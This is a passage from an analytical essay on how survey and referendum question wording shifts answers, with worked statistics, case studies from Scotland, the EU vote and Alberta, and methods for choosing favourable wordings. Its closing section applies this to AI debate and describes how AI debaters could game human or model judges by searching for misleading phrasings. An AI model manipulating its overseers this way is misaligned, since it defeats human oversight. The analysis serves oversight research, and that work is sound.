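Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, combined replications of 13 psychology findings into one short computer session and ran it with 36 samples totaling 6,344 people. Twenty-seven samples took part in laboratories and nine online, and 25 of the 36 came from the United States.

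Three of the findings came from survey experiments described above, on forbid/allow wording, reporters from a Communist country, and the two scales for hours of television. A fourth was Lorge and Curtiss's 1936 finding that people agreed more with a remark praising "a little rebellion, now and then" when they thought it came from Thomas Jefferson than when they thought it came from Lenin. The new version used George Washington and Osama bin Laden as the sources.

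The project expressed each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Item | Original d | Repeated d, all samples pooled | Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid/allow | 0.65 | 1.96 | 35 of 36 |
| Television scales | 0.50 | 0.49 | 24 of 36 |
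| Reporters | 0.16 | 0.30 | 13 of 36 |
| Source of a quotation | Not available | 0.32 | 17 of 36 |

All four effects were significant in the pooled data. The low counts for the reporters and the quotation mostly reflect small samples.

These values of d are easier to judge as percentage points. For a yes-or-no item with two equal groups,

φ = √(χ²/N)
shift = 2φ√(p(1 − p))

where χ² is the test statistic, N is the number of people and p is the share of everyone who gave the answer. For the television scales, χ² was 342.4 with 5,899 people, so φ is 0.24 and the shift is at most 24 points. The original shift was 21.

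For the reporters question, φ is 0.15 in the replication, so the shift is at most 15 points. The original percentages were 37 and 73, a 36-point shift, which corresponds to a d of about 0.8, not the 0.16 in the table. The replicated effect is therefore less than half the size of the original, although the table makes it look larger.

The forbid/allow result needs even more caution. χ² was 3,088.7 with 6,292 people, so φ is 0.70. Since percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, the shift must have been between 66 and 70 points, more than three times Rugg's. That would mean at least 66 percent of participants refused to allow the speeches while at most 34 percent wanted to forbid them, which is hard to believe of samples made up mostly of college students.

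The figure of 1.96 may come from comparing the plain "yes" answers to the two questions. Someone who tolerates the speeches says yes to "allow" and no to "forbid", so a tolerant sample would produce a huge difference even if the two verbs worked as perfect opposites. The project's data are public, so another researcher could check. Until someone does, the figure is weak evidence about the size of the asymmetry, and the older experiments are a better guide.

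Klein and colleagues concluded that results depended far more on which effect was tested than on which sample was used. Results for the television scales and the reporters varied between samples no more than chance would produce. But Silber and colleagues point out that Klein's samples were haphazard. Their own probability samples gave less uniform results, with the word "freedom" raising support in only five of 11 countries.

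Repeating the same items at 36 sites also provides little evidence about other items. Monin and Oppenheimer make this criticism in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, even though the project had successfully repeated one of their own findings, that people who see a man roll three sixes infer that he has been rolling for a long time. In their original research they had also tried 16 different situations, and the effect was stronger in some and absent in others. They found that one laboratory study more convincing than 36 repeats of a single situation would have been. By the same reasoning, the Dutch voting website with 16 statements and the 53 questions about false beliefs are better evidence about wording in general than any number of repeats of Rugg's question.

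Researchers also disputed whether the television item was a true repeat. Schwarz and Strack, two of the original researchers, had built the 1983 scales around the German average of slightly more than two hours a day. Americans in 2013 watched more than five hours on average, so Schwarz and Strack argued that the repeat had no truly high scale. Klein and colleagues replied that their participants were mostly students, and that people aged 18 to 24 watched about three hours. The repeated effect also nearly matched the original. Their reply is a good one for this item, though it relies on a guess about how much television the students watched.

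*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a much larger project, covers 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. New tests gave a significant result in the original direction for 55.1 percent of the claims, or 49.3 percent when weighted by paper. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new tests. *Many labs 2*, the successor to the first Many Labs project, found a median d of 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

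Survey wording effects seem to replicate better than that. On the same correlation scale, the replicated effects for the television scales and the reporters are about 0.24 and 0.15. But the comparison somewhat favors the survey items, because Klein and colleagues deliberately included some effects they already knew to be dependable, while the 2026 project drew its papers at random from the journals before checking which were feasible to test.

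### Whether inspection is enough

Fowler (2004), in *More on the value of split ballots*, argues against relying on experienced question writers to judge, by reading two versions, whether the difference will matter, even if the direction of the shift is often predictable. He presents six experiments, five with about 75 people per version and one with about 340.

Two of the experiments tested the effect of adding examples to a question. One asked on how many of the past 30 days people had done strenuous tasks around the home. The average was 4.66 days when the question gave examples such as chopping wood and scrubbing floors, and 2.72 days when it didn't. The other asked how long it had been since people's last dental visit. Sixty percent reported a visit in the past six months when the question listed the kinds of dentist to include, compared with 57 percent when it didn't. Fowler doubts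 that even a skilled designer could have reliably predicted both results.

In another pair, the two versions looked almost equivalent. When asked whether they had ever had at least 12 drinks in any one year, 71 percent said yes, compared with 53 percent when asked whether they had ever averaged more than one drink per month in any one year. Fowler thinks some people took the second version to require a drink in every month. The versions also differ for someone who had exactly 12 drinks, but that could hardly account for 18 points.

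The groups are so small that the dental comparison has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it can't rule out a sizable effect. Another of the six comparisons, on injuries caused by the respondent's own driving, rests on about six people in one group and one or two in the other. Fowler showed that the results are surprising, but he didn't ask any experts to predict them, so we don't know how often experts would be wrong. Someone might have guessed that examples would help with a vague word like "strenuous" but not with a clear one like "dentist".

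Interviews before a survey can reveal unclear wording. Before Fowler's experiment on chronic illness, his team asked volunteers how they understood the question and found that they disagreed about what a "medical condition" was. The team then wrote a version that began by asking about doctor visits and medicines. In a split ballot, this version raised the share of respondents counted as having a chronic condition from 38 to 56 percent. The interviews alone could not have shown the size of that effect.

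Krosnick reports that when the same questionnaire goes through separate rounds of ordinary pretests, the problems found in one round can have a remarkably low correlation with those found in another. Think-aloud interviews also tend to give different results from one round to the next, though each round may be finding different real problems.

### What lies behind an answer that moves

The same shift in percentages may mean that people have no opinion, that they have one and the question distorts it, or that they have mixed feelings and the question affects which ones come to mind.

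The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on the issues pollsters ask about. He compared interviews with the same Americans from 1956, 1958 and 1960 and found that many had changed sides without any clear trend. He concluded that some people were answering more or less at random, and such answers became known as *non-attitudes*.

Suppose that a share u of the public has no opinion, that these people say yes with probability q_A under one wording and q_B under another, and that wording affects nobody else. Then

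shift = u(q_A − q_B)

If wording changes only the answers of people who have no opinion, the shift can't be larger than their share of the population. For this to explain the whole gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", at least 39 percent of Americans would need to have no opinion about either, and if the share were exactly 39 percent, all of them would have to follow the label.

The answers to Schuman and Presser's questions about obscure laws are good evidence that non-attitudes exist, but Krosnick's review suggests that non-attitudes don't explain most answers. If many people were answering at random, offering a "no opinion" option should remove them and make the remaining answers more reliable, but three studies found no gain in reliability. When researchers in other studies pressed people who had said they had no opinion to give one, their answers proved valid and predictive.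 Some people choose "no opinion" because they are torn or don't understand the question.

Another view is that people have a fixed attitude and the question distorts how they report it. The forbid/allow experiments fit this view well, since the two verbs seem to measure one attitude. If all wording effects were like this, researchers could in principle measure and remove each distortion, leaving one correct percentage.

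John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a third account in 1992. On most issues, people have considerations on both sides. When asked a question, they answer from the few that come to mind, which depend on recent events and on the question itself.

Suppose a woman has ten considerations about a policy, six for it and four against. A question brings three of them to mind at random, and she answers with the majority. There are 120 ways to choose three from ten, and in 80 of them at least two favor the policy, so she says yes 67 percent of the time. If a new wording makes her aware of two more objections, she has six on each side and says yes 50 percent of the time, even though her view of the original ten considerations hasn't changed.

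A question that states an objection can have a larger effect. If it names one of her four objections, that one is certain to come to mind, and she says yes only if the other two considerations that come to mind are both favorable, which happens 42 percent of the time. The model treats all considerations as equally important, but real ones aren't. Krosnick describes experiments in which people gave more weight to information that came later in a question, apparently because they assumed that researchers start with background and finish with what matters.

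The model also explains why Converse's evidence was ambiguous. If an interviewer asks the woman the same question twice, and she draws a fresh three considerations each time, the chance that her answers match is only 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for someone who tosses a coin. Asking one question twice can therefore barely distinguish her real leaning toward the policy from no leaning at all. Asking many questions on the same topic could, because only her answers would lean toward yes. She would also become more consistent if she thought longer. With five considerations in mind, she says yes 74 percent of the time, and with all ten she always does.

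Under the sampling account, there may be no single correct percentage. The 67 percent and the 50 percent both accurately record how she answers with different things in mind. A poll with one wording doesn't measure what she would say after considering everything.

No account fits every edit. The sampling model fits the trade question that mentioned job losses and the German question about Libya that stressed a humanitarian purpose. Satisficing fits answer-order effects better, since hearing "plenty" last gives respondents no new fact about oil. None of the three accounts is needed when an edit changes what the question is about, as using the word "welfare" may.

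### Whether strong opinions resist wording

People often assume that wording mainly affects respondents who don't care much about an issue, which follows naturally from the idea of non-attitudes. If this were true, pollsters could trust the answers of people with strong views.

Krosnick and Schuman tested in 1988 whether question edits affect people with weaker opinions more, and mostly found no support for the idea. According to Krosnick's later review, answer order did not have a larger effect on people who were less certain of their opinions, cared less about the topic or had weaker feelings, and acquiescence was no more common among them. Holleman and colleagues note that the forbid/allow effect was larger among people with intense attitudes. In 2000, Bassili and Krosnick used further measures of strength, including how quickly people answered, and found that whether strength mattered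 depended on the kind of edit and on the measure.

A single survey is a weak test of the assumption that edits shift answers more among people with weak opinions. Suppose an edit shifts answers by 20 points among people with weak opinions and by 10 among people with strong ones, and a poll of 1,500 has equal numbers of each. The standard error is 3.7 points for each shift and 5.2 for the difference between them, so the poll would miss the difference about half the time. But low power can't explain results in the opposite direction, as with forbid/allow.

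Another possible reason comes from the sampling model. The table shows how often people with different sets of considerations would say yes before and after a change in wording adds two objections.

| Considerations for | Considerations against | Yes, as first asked | Yes, with two more objections | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| 6 | 4 | 67 | 50 | 17 |
| 8 | 2 | 93 | 76 | 17 |
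| 10 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 66 | 57 | 8 |

The new wording moves a person with eight reasons on one side and two on the other by 17 points, the same as a person with six and four, even though the first person has a much clearer opinion. One-sidedness protects people only when it is nearly complete. Having more considerations helps more. The person in the last row has the same balance as the person in the second row but twice as many considerations, and moves half as far.

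Order effects and acquiescence have generally been larger among people with weaker verbal and reasoning skills, who may bring fewer considerations to mind, though researchers now dispute the link between acquiescence and schooling. Krosnick describes an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which a strong recency effect disappeared when earlier questions had covered the same topic. Those questions probably helped people recall what they knew, but they seem unlikely to have made people care much more. So knowledge that comes readily to mind may do more than strong feeling to keep an answer stable. Nobody seems to have tested that directly across the different kinds of edit.

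### Whether relations between answers survive

The hypothesis of form-resistant correlation is that wording changes the percentages but not how answers relate to other variables. If it holds, a researcher comparing men's and women's support for a policy needn't worry much about the wording.

The hypothesis amounts to a simple condition. Call the two versions A and B, and let s₁ and s₂ be the shifts from A to B in two groups. Then

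gap between groups under B − gap between groups under A = s₁ − s₂

An edit leaves the gap between two groups unchanged only if it moves both by the same amount. A 10-point shift in only one group can create a false difference, even though a 40-point shift in both would not.

Several results support the hypothesis. Questions with "forbid" and "allow" showed much the same trend in tolerance from 1940 to the 1970s. The order of questions on abortion and campaign money changed the percentages in each country but hardly changed how the countries ranked. Offering a "no opinion" option mostly didn't change the relation between opinions and education, and Krosnick found that it generally didn't strengthen the relations between answers.

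Other results contradict it. In the 1982 question about men and politics, asking for agreement raised support by 21.8 points among people who had not finished 12 years of school and by 4.4 points among people with some college. The less educated group's odds of giving the answer were 3.7 times as high as the college group's when people were asked to agree, and twice as high when they could choose, so the difference isn't just because percentages have more room to move in the middle of the scale.

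Edits can also change the correlations between opinions. People who put little effort into a long questionnaire tended to give every item the same rating, and Krosnick reports that this made the correlations between ratings more positive, or less negative, when the items came later. Reversing the statements about fake news stories weakened the link between politics and belief.

Many studies that found no change in a relation were too small to detect one. With 1,500 people divided into two equal groups, s₁ and s₂ must differ by about 10 points for the difference to be significant. It took hundreds of Gallup's telephone experiments to establish that the order of the options shifted answers by 2.3 points more among the least educated people than among those with some college. A difference that small would rarely change a researcher's conclusion, though.

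The hypothesis is therefore fairly safe for small shifts, where there is little to distort. Whether it holds for large shifts depends on who moves, and an edit that gives careless or poorly informed people an easy answer will often move some groups more than others. Even a trend may be distorted over a long period. If the 1982 shifts stayed at 21.8 points for the less educated group and 4.4 for everyone else, but the less educated group fell from half of the population to a fifth, the average shift would drop from 13.1 to 7.9 points. The agree-disagree version would then show about 5 points more decline in the belief than the version with choices. The two versions showed much the same decline between 1974 and 1982, but eight years is a short time for a population's schooling to change.

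## Wording chosen by someone with a stake in the answer

The researchers in the earlier sections varied wording to learn its effects, usually to help question writers avoid shifting the answers. A government that calls a referendum, or a campaign that pays for a poll, may want to shift them. For this reason, the United Kingdom has an independent body, the Electoral Commission, that checks referendum questions. The law requires it to report whether voters will understand a proposed question. Its own guidelines add that the wording must be neutral, meaning it should not mislead voters or encourage them to prefer one answer (Electoral Commission, 2015).

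### Scotland and "Do you agree"

The Scottish Government, whose leaders campaigned for independence, planned to ask voters "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" Acquiescence would have favored the government's side. The parties opposed to independence set up a panel to write a rival version. According to Liberal Democrat Voice's *Electoral Commission advises SNP to change Independence Referendum question*, the panel proposed a statement that Scotland should become an independent state, with the answers "I agree" and "I do not agree". Acquiescence would have favored independence under this wording too, so the proposal could have hurt the panel's own side.

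The Commission hired the polling company Ipsos to test the government's question. Ipsos held in-depth interviews with 203 people and ten focus groups with 62 people in November and December 2012 (*Referendum on Scottish Independence*). Participants found the question clear and could answer it as they intended. But many, including supporters of independence, thought "Do you agree" might lead people toward yes. *Electoral Commission rejects SNP’s biased referendum question* (Ashcroft, 2013) quotes a voter who said people were free to say no, but that doing so "goes against the grain with that word".

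Ipsos recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?" instead. The House of Commons Scottish Affairs Committee had also argued that the original wording would lead people to say yes, according to its *Committee welcomes Scottish Government’s change of position on referendum question* (2013). A University of Edinburgh blog post reports that the Scottish Government and both campaigns accepted the new question at once.

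None of this measured how far the wording shifted answers. Participants guessed that "Do you agree" would have no major impact on the result and would sway only people who were very undecided or "easily led". Their guesses are weak evidence, because people who agree out of habit may not notice doing it. Detecting a shift of 5 points, at the low end of what acquiescence usually produces, would have taken a split ballot with about 1,600 people per version. In September 2014, 45 percent voted yes and 55 percent voted no, so a 5-point shift toward yes would have produced a near tie. A shift that large seems unlikely after a long campaign on a question that most voters had thought about, but the interviews can't rule it out.

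### Remain or leave

In its 2015 bill for the referendum on European Union membership, the government proposed the question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with yes and no as the answers. This was one of two wordings the Commission had suggested in 2013, when a member of Parliament introduced an earlier bill. The other added "or leave the European Union" to the question and had "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union" as the answers. The Commission did not have time to test this second version fully in 2013.

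In 2015 the research agency GfK held five focus groups, 24 in-depth interviews and 65 shorter ones, and the Commission also invited comments from campaigners, academics and the public. Critics called the yes/no version biased mainly because it named only one of the options and because "yes" meant keeping things as they were. The Commission did not think the question was significantly leading, but it worried that people who wanted to leave would doubt the result if the country voted to remain. It recommended the second wording, and the government accepted the recommendation.

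The Commission's consultation was itself open to people with a stake in the answer. In *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, Renwick and Hazell note that many of the public comments repeated or resembled the official submission from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the EU, while the Labour Party made no submission. The Commission warned that the comments did not necessarily represent public opinion, but it also wrote that it had taken them seriously when making its decision. Renwick and Hazell add that the change broke with normal practice, since only six of the 264 referendums held in independent democracies since 1990 had not used a yes/no question.

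Two pollsters had already tried similar wordings on random parts of their samples. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* reports that in ICM's poll of May 2015, the side for staying led by 18 points when its answer was "yes" and by 10 when its answer was "remain". ComRes compared "yes" with "stay in" a month later, and the lead fell from 27 points to 18. Each person who switches sides counts twice in the lead, so the wording shifted support for staying by something like 4 points. If about 500 people saw each version, the standard error of the change in the lead is around 6 points for one poll and 4 points for the average of the two, so the average change of 8.5 points is about two standard errors from zero.

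Leave won in June 2016 by 51.9 to 48.1 percent, a 3.8-point lead. The original question would have produced a narrow Remain victory if the whole 8.5 points had carried over from the polls to the vote, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would have. Number Cruncher Politics noted in 2015 that most people did not care much about Europe, and that the wording might matter differently once they paid attention. ComRes (2015) pointed out that "no" had won both the 2011 referendum on the voting system and the Scottish independence referendum. In Chatham House's *The EU Referendum vote will go to whoever offers a safer future* (2015), a pollster who was wary of yes/no questions in general still argued that the issue would matter more than the comfort of voting yes.

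The two victories for "no" don't show that "yes" has no advantage, since "no" might have won by more under another wording. The direct test would be to give random groups of voters differently worded ballots, as California does in effect with the order of candidates' names. A referendum gives everyone the same question, so the evidence that its wording moves votes comes from polls and lacks this direct test.

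Wording can also affect a vote before anyone reads the ballot. Renwick and Hazell observed that "leave" fits easily into a slogan, and two groups had already named themselves Leave.eu and Vote Leave, while the other side had chosen Britain Stronger in Europe. A split ballot could not detect this effect, because the campaigns reach both halves of the sample.

The Commission advised on the Scottish independence question in 2013. According to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, the Commission asked for the right to assess the question again before any second vote, even if the wording stayed the same.

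### Alberta's question about a question

Albertans will vote on October 19, 2026, on a question that their government wrote after two rival petitions. Snyder (2026), in *Danielle Smith says she will put her own separation-related referendum question*, reports that the petitions together gathered more than 700,000 signatures and that Premier Danielle Smith's question copied neither. The separatist petition's question began "Do you agree that", according to Elections Alberta. A court quashed Elections Alberta's approval of that petition, and the case went to appeal.

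Smith's 37-word question asks whether Alberta should remain a province of Canada or whether its government should begin the legal process for a binding referendum on separation, AM800 CKLW reports. These options are not opposites, because someone who wants independence has no option that grants it, and someone who wants to stay in Canada might choose the second to settle the argument. According to CFJC Today, a lawyer for the separatist petition group accused Smith of betraying her supporters by not offering a binding vote, and the leader of a pro-independence party called the question "spineless".

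In May, the Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation* (2026) compared the official question with a simpler one. On the official question, 60 percent would vote against starting the process and 35 percent for it, and half of Albertans found the wording confusing. When the choice was to leave or stay, 67 percent would stay. The 7-point difference may reflect confusion, but it could also come from people who want to stay in Canada and don't object to a binding vote. The institute also described the official choice as a yes or a no, whereas Elections Alberta says voters will choose between two options.

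Officials planned to put the Alberta separation ballot at the top of a stack of ten, according to rdnewsNOW's *Alberta separation question to be atop stack of ten colour-coded ballots* (2026). Voters who work down the stack would answer it before the other nine questions, and it may affect their answers to those.

### The questions from "Yes, Prime Minister"

In an episode of the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, the civil servant Sir Humphrey Appleby shows a colleague how a pollster can get opposite results on bringing back National Service, or compulsory military service. He asks one series of questions that leads toward one answer and another that leads toward the other. Ipsos tested both series online on February 2–4, 2024, giving each to half of a sample of 2,158 adults aged 16 to 75 (*Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters*).

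Ipsos' *Yes, Prime Minister* (2024) gives the full results. In the half asked the first series of questions, 52 percent were worried about young people without jobs, 81 percent were worried about teenage crime, 72 percent saw a lack of discipline in comprehensive schools, and 59 percent thought young people would welcome some authority and leadership. They were then asked whether they would favor reintroducing National Service, and 45 percent said yes and 38 percent said no. In the other half, 63 percent were worried about the danger of war, 73 percent were worried about the growth of armaments, and 79 percent saw a danger in giving young people guns and teaching them how to kill. They were then asked instead whether they would oppose reintroducing National Service, and 48 percent said yes and 34 percent said no.

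Support therefore led by 7 points in one half of the sample and trailed by 14 in the other. If a "no" to the second question counts as support, 45 percent of the first group were in favor, compared with 34 percent of the second. The 11-point gap is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is much less clear that the leading questions caused the 11-point difference, because Ipsos also changed the final question. The two final questions make the same claim but are worded in opposite directions, and acquiescence typically produces a difference of 5 to 15 points between such versions even without leading questions, so the leading questions may have added a lot or nothing.

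Four groups would have separated the two causes, with each series followed by "in favor" for some people and "oppose" for others. The same 2,158 people would have been enough, because measuring the effect of the series would still mean comparing about 1,079 people who heard one series with about 1,079 who heard the other. A fifth group that heard neither series would show whether one had moved people more than the other.

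Ipsos says it would never ask about a real policy this way. It also says that Sir Humphrey's trick depends on hiding the earlier questions, which British Polling Council rules forbid. Pollsters must publish all the relevant questions in the order they asked them. This lets readers see a leading series, but it gives less protection against a client who tries many wordings privately and then publishes a poll with the most favorable one.

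### Picking the best of many wordings

ComRes advised the campaigns in the EU referendum to test different wordings, then argue to the Commission for one that presented the options fairly. A campaign could do the testing without arguing for a fair wording.

Suppose it drafts n wordings, all of which look acceptable. Each has a true effect on support, and these effects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ. The campaign tests each wording on a separate sample, which adds an error with a standard deviation of σ, and keeps the wording that scores highest. Then

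expected true effect of the chosen wording = m × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

where m is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Suppose a campaign tests 100 wordings on 1,000 people each and picks the one with the largest measured effect. If the true effects average zero with a standard deviation (τ) of 3 points, and the sampling error (σ) is about 1.6 points, the measured effects have a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The highest of the 100 should then be about 2.51 × 3.4, or 8.5 points. Part of that is luck, because only τ²/(τ² + σ²), or 78 percent, of the variation in measured effects is real. The expected true effect of the chosen wording is therefore 6.7 points, which the campaign gains without knowing why the wording works.

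The table shows what different budgets would buy if τ is 3.

| Wordings tested | People per wording | Interviews in all | Expected true effect of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.1 |
| 25 | 400 | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 8.6 |

For a fixed budget, it hardly matters whether the campaign tests a few wordings on many people each or many wordings on a few people each. Even with 10,000 interviews, it gains about 4 points, roughly the size of the shift in the EU polls.

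The result depends most on τ, the standard deviation of the wordings' true effects. If τ were 1 point instead of 3, the winner of 100 wordings tested on 1,000 people each would gain only 1.3 points. Gallup's experiments on answer order suggested a value near 3, but they compared different questions, and rewordings of one question could vary more or less than that. The formula also assumes that the wordings' effects are independent. If half of the variance were common to all the wordings because they share most of their words, choosing among them could exploit only the other half, and the expected gain would fall from 6.7 to 4.3 points. But real effects may include a few very large ones that a bell curve would not predict, as with "welfare", and testing many wordings is a good way to find them.

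The campaign can test the winner again on new people to find out how much of the 8.5 points was luck, but everyone else sees only that one question. Interviews like those in Scotland can catch a phrase that sounds loaded, but a winner chosen from 100 ordinary-looking versions may not sound loaded. A regulator could use a split ballot to compare the question with a plain wording. With 750 people per version, it would detect a true 6.7-point shift about three times in four.

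### Choosing which questions to ask

Someone who writes a whole questionnaire can also choose its subjects. In *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) examined how someone could manipulate Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice website that up to a fifth of eligible voters used in 2023. They calculated how various forms of manipulation would change a party's visibility, meaning its share of the top recommendations.

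A designer who kept only the questions that suited a party best could raise its visibility by up to 261 percent. In the canton of St. Gallen, using the 12 of the 75 questions that most favored the Green Party would more than double its visibility. A designer could also ask the same thing twice in different words, which doubles its weight in the recommendation. None of these effects requires users to change their answers.

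Reordering the questions had a much smaller effect, raising a party's visibility by at most 6 percent. People skip later questions more often. About 96 percent answered the first question and 87 percent the last, so a designer could help a party by putting its best questions early and its worst at the end. To simulate this, Berdoz and colleagues took complete sets of answers, put the questions in the best order for each party, and deleted answers at the rate people normally skip questions.

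Berdoz and colleagues mention that an early question may influence later answers, which is what survey researchers usually mean by a question-order effect, but their simulation only deleted answers. The 6 percent therefore measures the gain from skipping alone, and the total effect of order could be larger. Berdoz and colleagues rated both kinds of manipulation as unlikely. Both require some knowledge of how voters or candidates will answer, part of which a designer could get from earlier elections.

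### Forecasting a shift without asking anyone

Testing 100 wordings on 1,000 people each takes 100,000 interviews, which would be too expensive for most campaigns. A language model that could predict the results would make the search cheap.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work by Ashokkumar and colleagues shows models can predict many average effects in survey experiments but may systematically overestimate their size. The overestimate would matter to a pollster measuring how far a wording shifts answers, but much less to someone choosing a wording, because a model that doubled every effect would still rank the best wording first.

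What a campaign needs is a high correlation, r, between the predicted and the true effects of its candidate wordings. If both follow a bell curve, then

expected true effect of the wording with the highest forecast = r × τ × m

When τ is 3, a poll of 1,000 people per wording has an r of about 0.88, and a model with an r of 0.5 would be only as accurate as a poll of about 90 people per wording. But a campaign using that model would still gain 3.8 points by choosing among 100 wordings and 4.9 by choosing among 1,000, without interviewing anyone. It could then test a few finalists on real people.

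A model that predicts effects well across many different experiments may not do as well at ranking rewordings of a single question. Suppose its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true effects in a varied set of experiments have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between its forecasts and the true effects would be 0.89. If the effects of the rewordings have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation would drop to 0.51, because the differences between the wordings would be smaller than the model's errors.

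Models that simulate survey respondents can also react to things that don't affect people much. Cai and colleagues gave eight open-weight models, of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, the questions from an American experiment on affordable housing. People rated their support, from 1 to 4, for a development two miles from home and for one an eighth of a mile away, in random order. Among the 843 human respondents, support was lower for the nearby development, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters. One model, Qwen 2.5 14B, came close, at 0.242.

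Changing which development the questions asked about first shifted the gap between owners and renters in Qwen's answers by 0.367 points, more than the gap itself. Three other models also showed significant shifts. Among people, the estimated shift was 0.036, not significantly different from zero.

Cai and colleagues did not directly test the difference between models and people, and they warn against concluding that the models were more sensitive to order. The human estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.17 to 0.24, and the shifts for two of the models, 0.100 and 0.163, fall inside it. Qwen's shift is clearly outside it, which makes it the best evidence in the study for an order effect that people don't share. The models are also small, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

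A campaign that used such a model to choose a question order might therefore pick one that worked only on the model. Simulated answers also depended on the format. When three of the models had to give an explanation before choosing, 21 to 35 percent of their choices differed from those they made without one.

Larger models have also been inaccurate about what people do. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model EXAONE each answer a media survey as about 8,000 invented Koreans. The models' answers about using services such as generative AI and online video were off by 14 to 19 points on average. Correcting them with real data helped, but once a few hundred real answers were available, those alone gave a more accurate estimate.

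That finding concerns levels of support, but predicting wording effects requires only the differences between wordings. A model that overstates support by 15 points under every wording would still rank the wordings correctly. However, EXAONE's answers showed a bias consistent with acquiescence. If a model agrees more readily than people do, it will exaggerate the advantage of "Do you agree" over other wordings, which could make its ranking wrong.

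Language models can also help people who check questions. Metheney and Yehle (2025), in *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, asked two versions of ChatGPT from 2023 to find features of 262 survey questions that respondents might interpret differently. GPT-4 was 15 percentage points more likely than GPT-3.5 to flag leading or biasing wording. But the models could list up to five criticisms of every question, and they flagged vague terms in 98 percent of cases, so a flag alone is weak evidence of a problem. Metheney and Yehle did not test whether the flagged wordings changed anyone's answers, which would require a split ballot.

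## What this means for claims put to human judges in AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In a debate, the system that makes a claim also words it, and the judge reads it as written. A campaign, by contrast, has to find a favorable wording with polls or forecasts, and a regulator may still overrule it. Whether debate works depends on how people respond to short written claims, which split ballots measure.

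### Why debate needs a judge who responds to content

In AI debate, two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so training rewards each system for persuading the judge.

In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them gives up on changing the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to know about passports beforehand or hear every argument about either place, but she does have to judge the last point correctly. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it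 is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

In the mathematical version, a function H replaces the judge. It takes the question q and the debaters' statements, and returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. When each debater makes one statement, Alice wins if

there is some x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 whatever y is

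where x is her statement and y is Bob's reply. Irving and colleagues prove that with more rounds and perfect play, a debate can settle questions far harder than any that H could answer alone. But the proof lets the theorist choose H, and so choose one that always checks the final statement correctly. A human judge may not do that.

The human judge H takes a string of words as input, and many different strings make the same claim. If H returns 1 for one phrasing and 0 for another, Alice can win by finding a phrasing that H accepts, so her victory no longer shows that her answer is true. The theory therefore needs a judge who gives the same verdict on every phrasing of a claim, or at least a way to work around the cases where the verdict changes.

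Irving (2025) addresses this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. A protocol can manage random errors by asking several times, but this doesn't fix systematic errors, because the judge gives the same wrong answer each time. Irving suggests assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without knowing which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, may then overwrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. Alice wins only if her argument holds up whichever answers he changes.

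The difficulty is that ε has to refer to some set of questions. A judge may be wrong on 2 percent of the questions people normally ask her, while trained debaters steer nearly every debate into that 2 percent. Choosing among wordings is one way to do it. Suppose each phrasing of a claim independently has a 2 percent chance of misleading the judge. With n phrasings to choose from, the chance that at least one of them misleads her is

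1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 18 percent for 10 phrasings and 87 percent for 100. If her errors depended only on the claim, the chance would stay at 2 percent however many phrasings the debater tried. Survey respondents fall somewhere between these extremes, because wording moves some answers a lot and others hardly at all.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. One person suggested giving some of the questions to expert teams with more time and comparing the answers. This helps only if the experts don't share the judge's error. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it a little, which its proposer called not amazing.

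*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training AI systems that do safety research against human reviewers concentrates the systems' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. An AI debater trained against human judges would similarly keep any phrasing that wins, even if the debater had no concept of manipulation.

Irving and colleagues also expect human time to be too scarce for judging every debate, so they propose training a model to predict the human verdict and using it to judge most of them. If wording affects people's verdicts, it will also affect an accurate model's predictions. Debaters could then cheaply test thousands of phrasings on the model, whereas a political campaign can test only as many as its polling budget allows.

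### Who controls each edit

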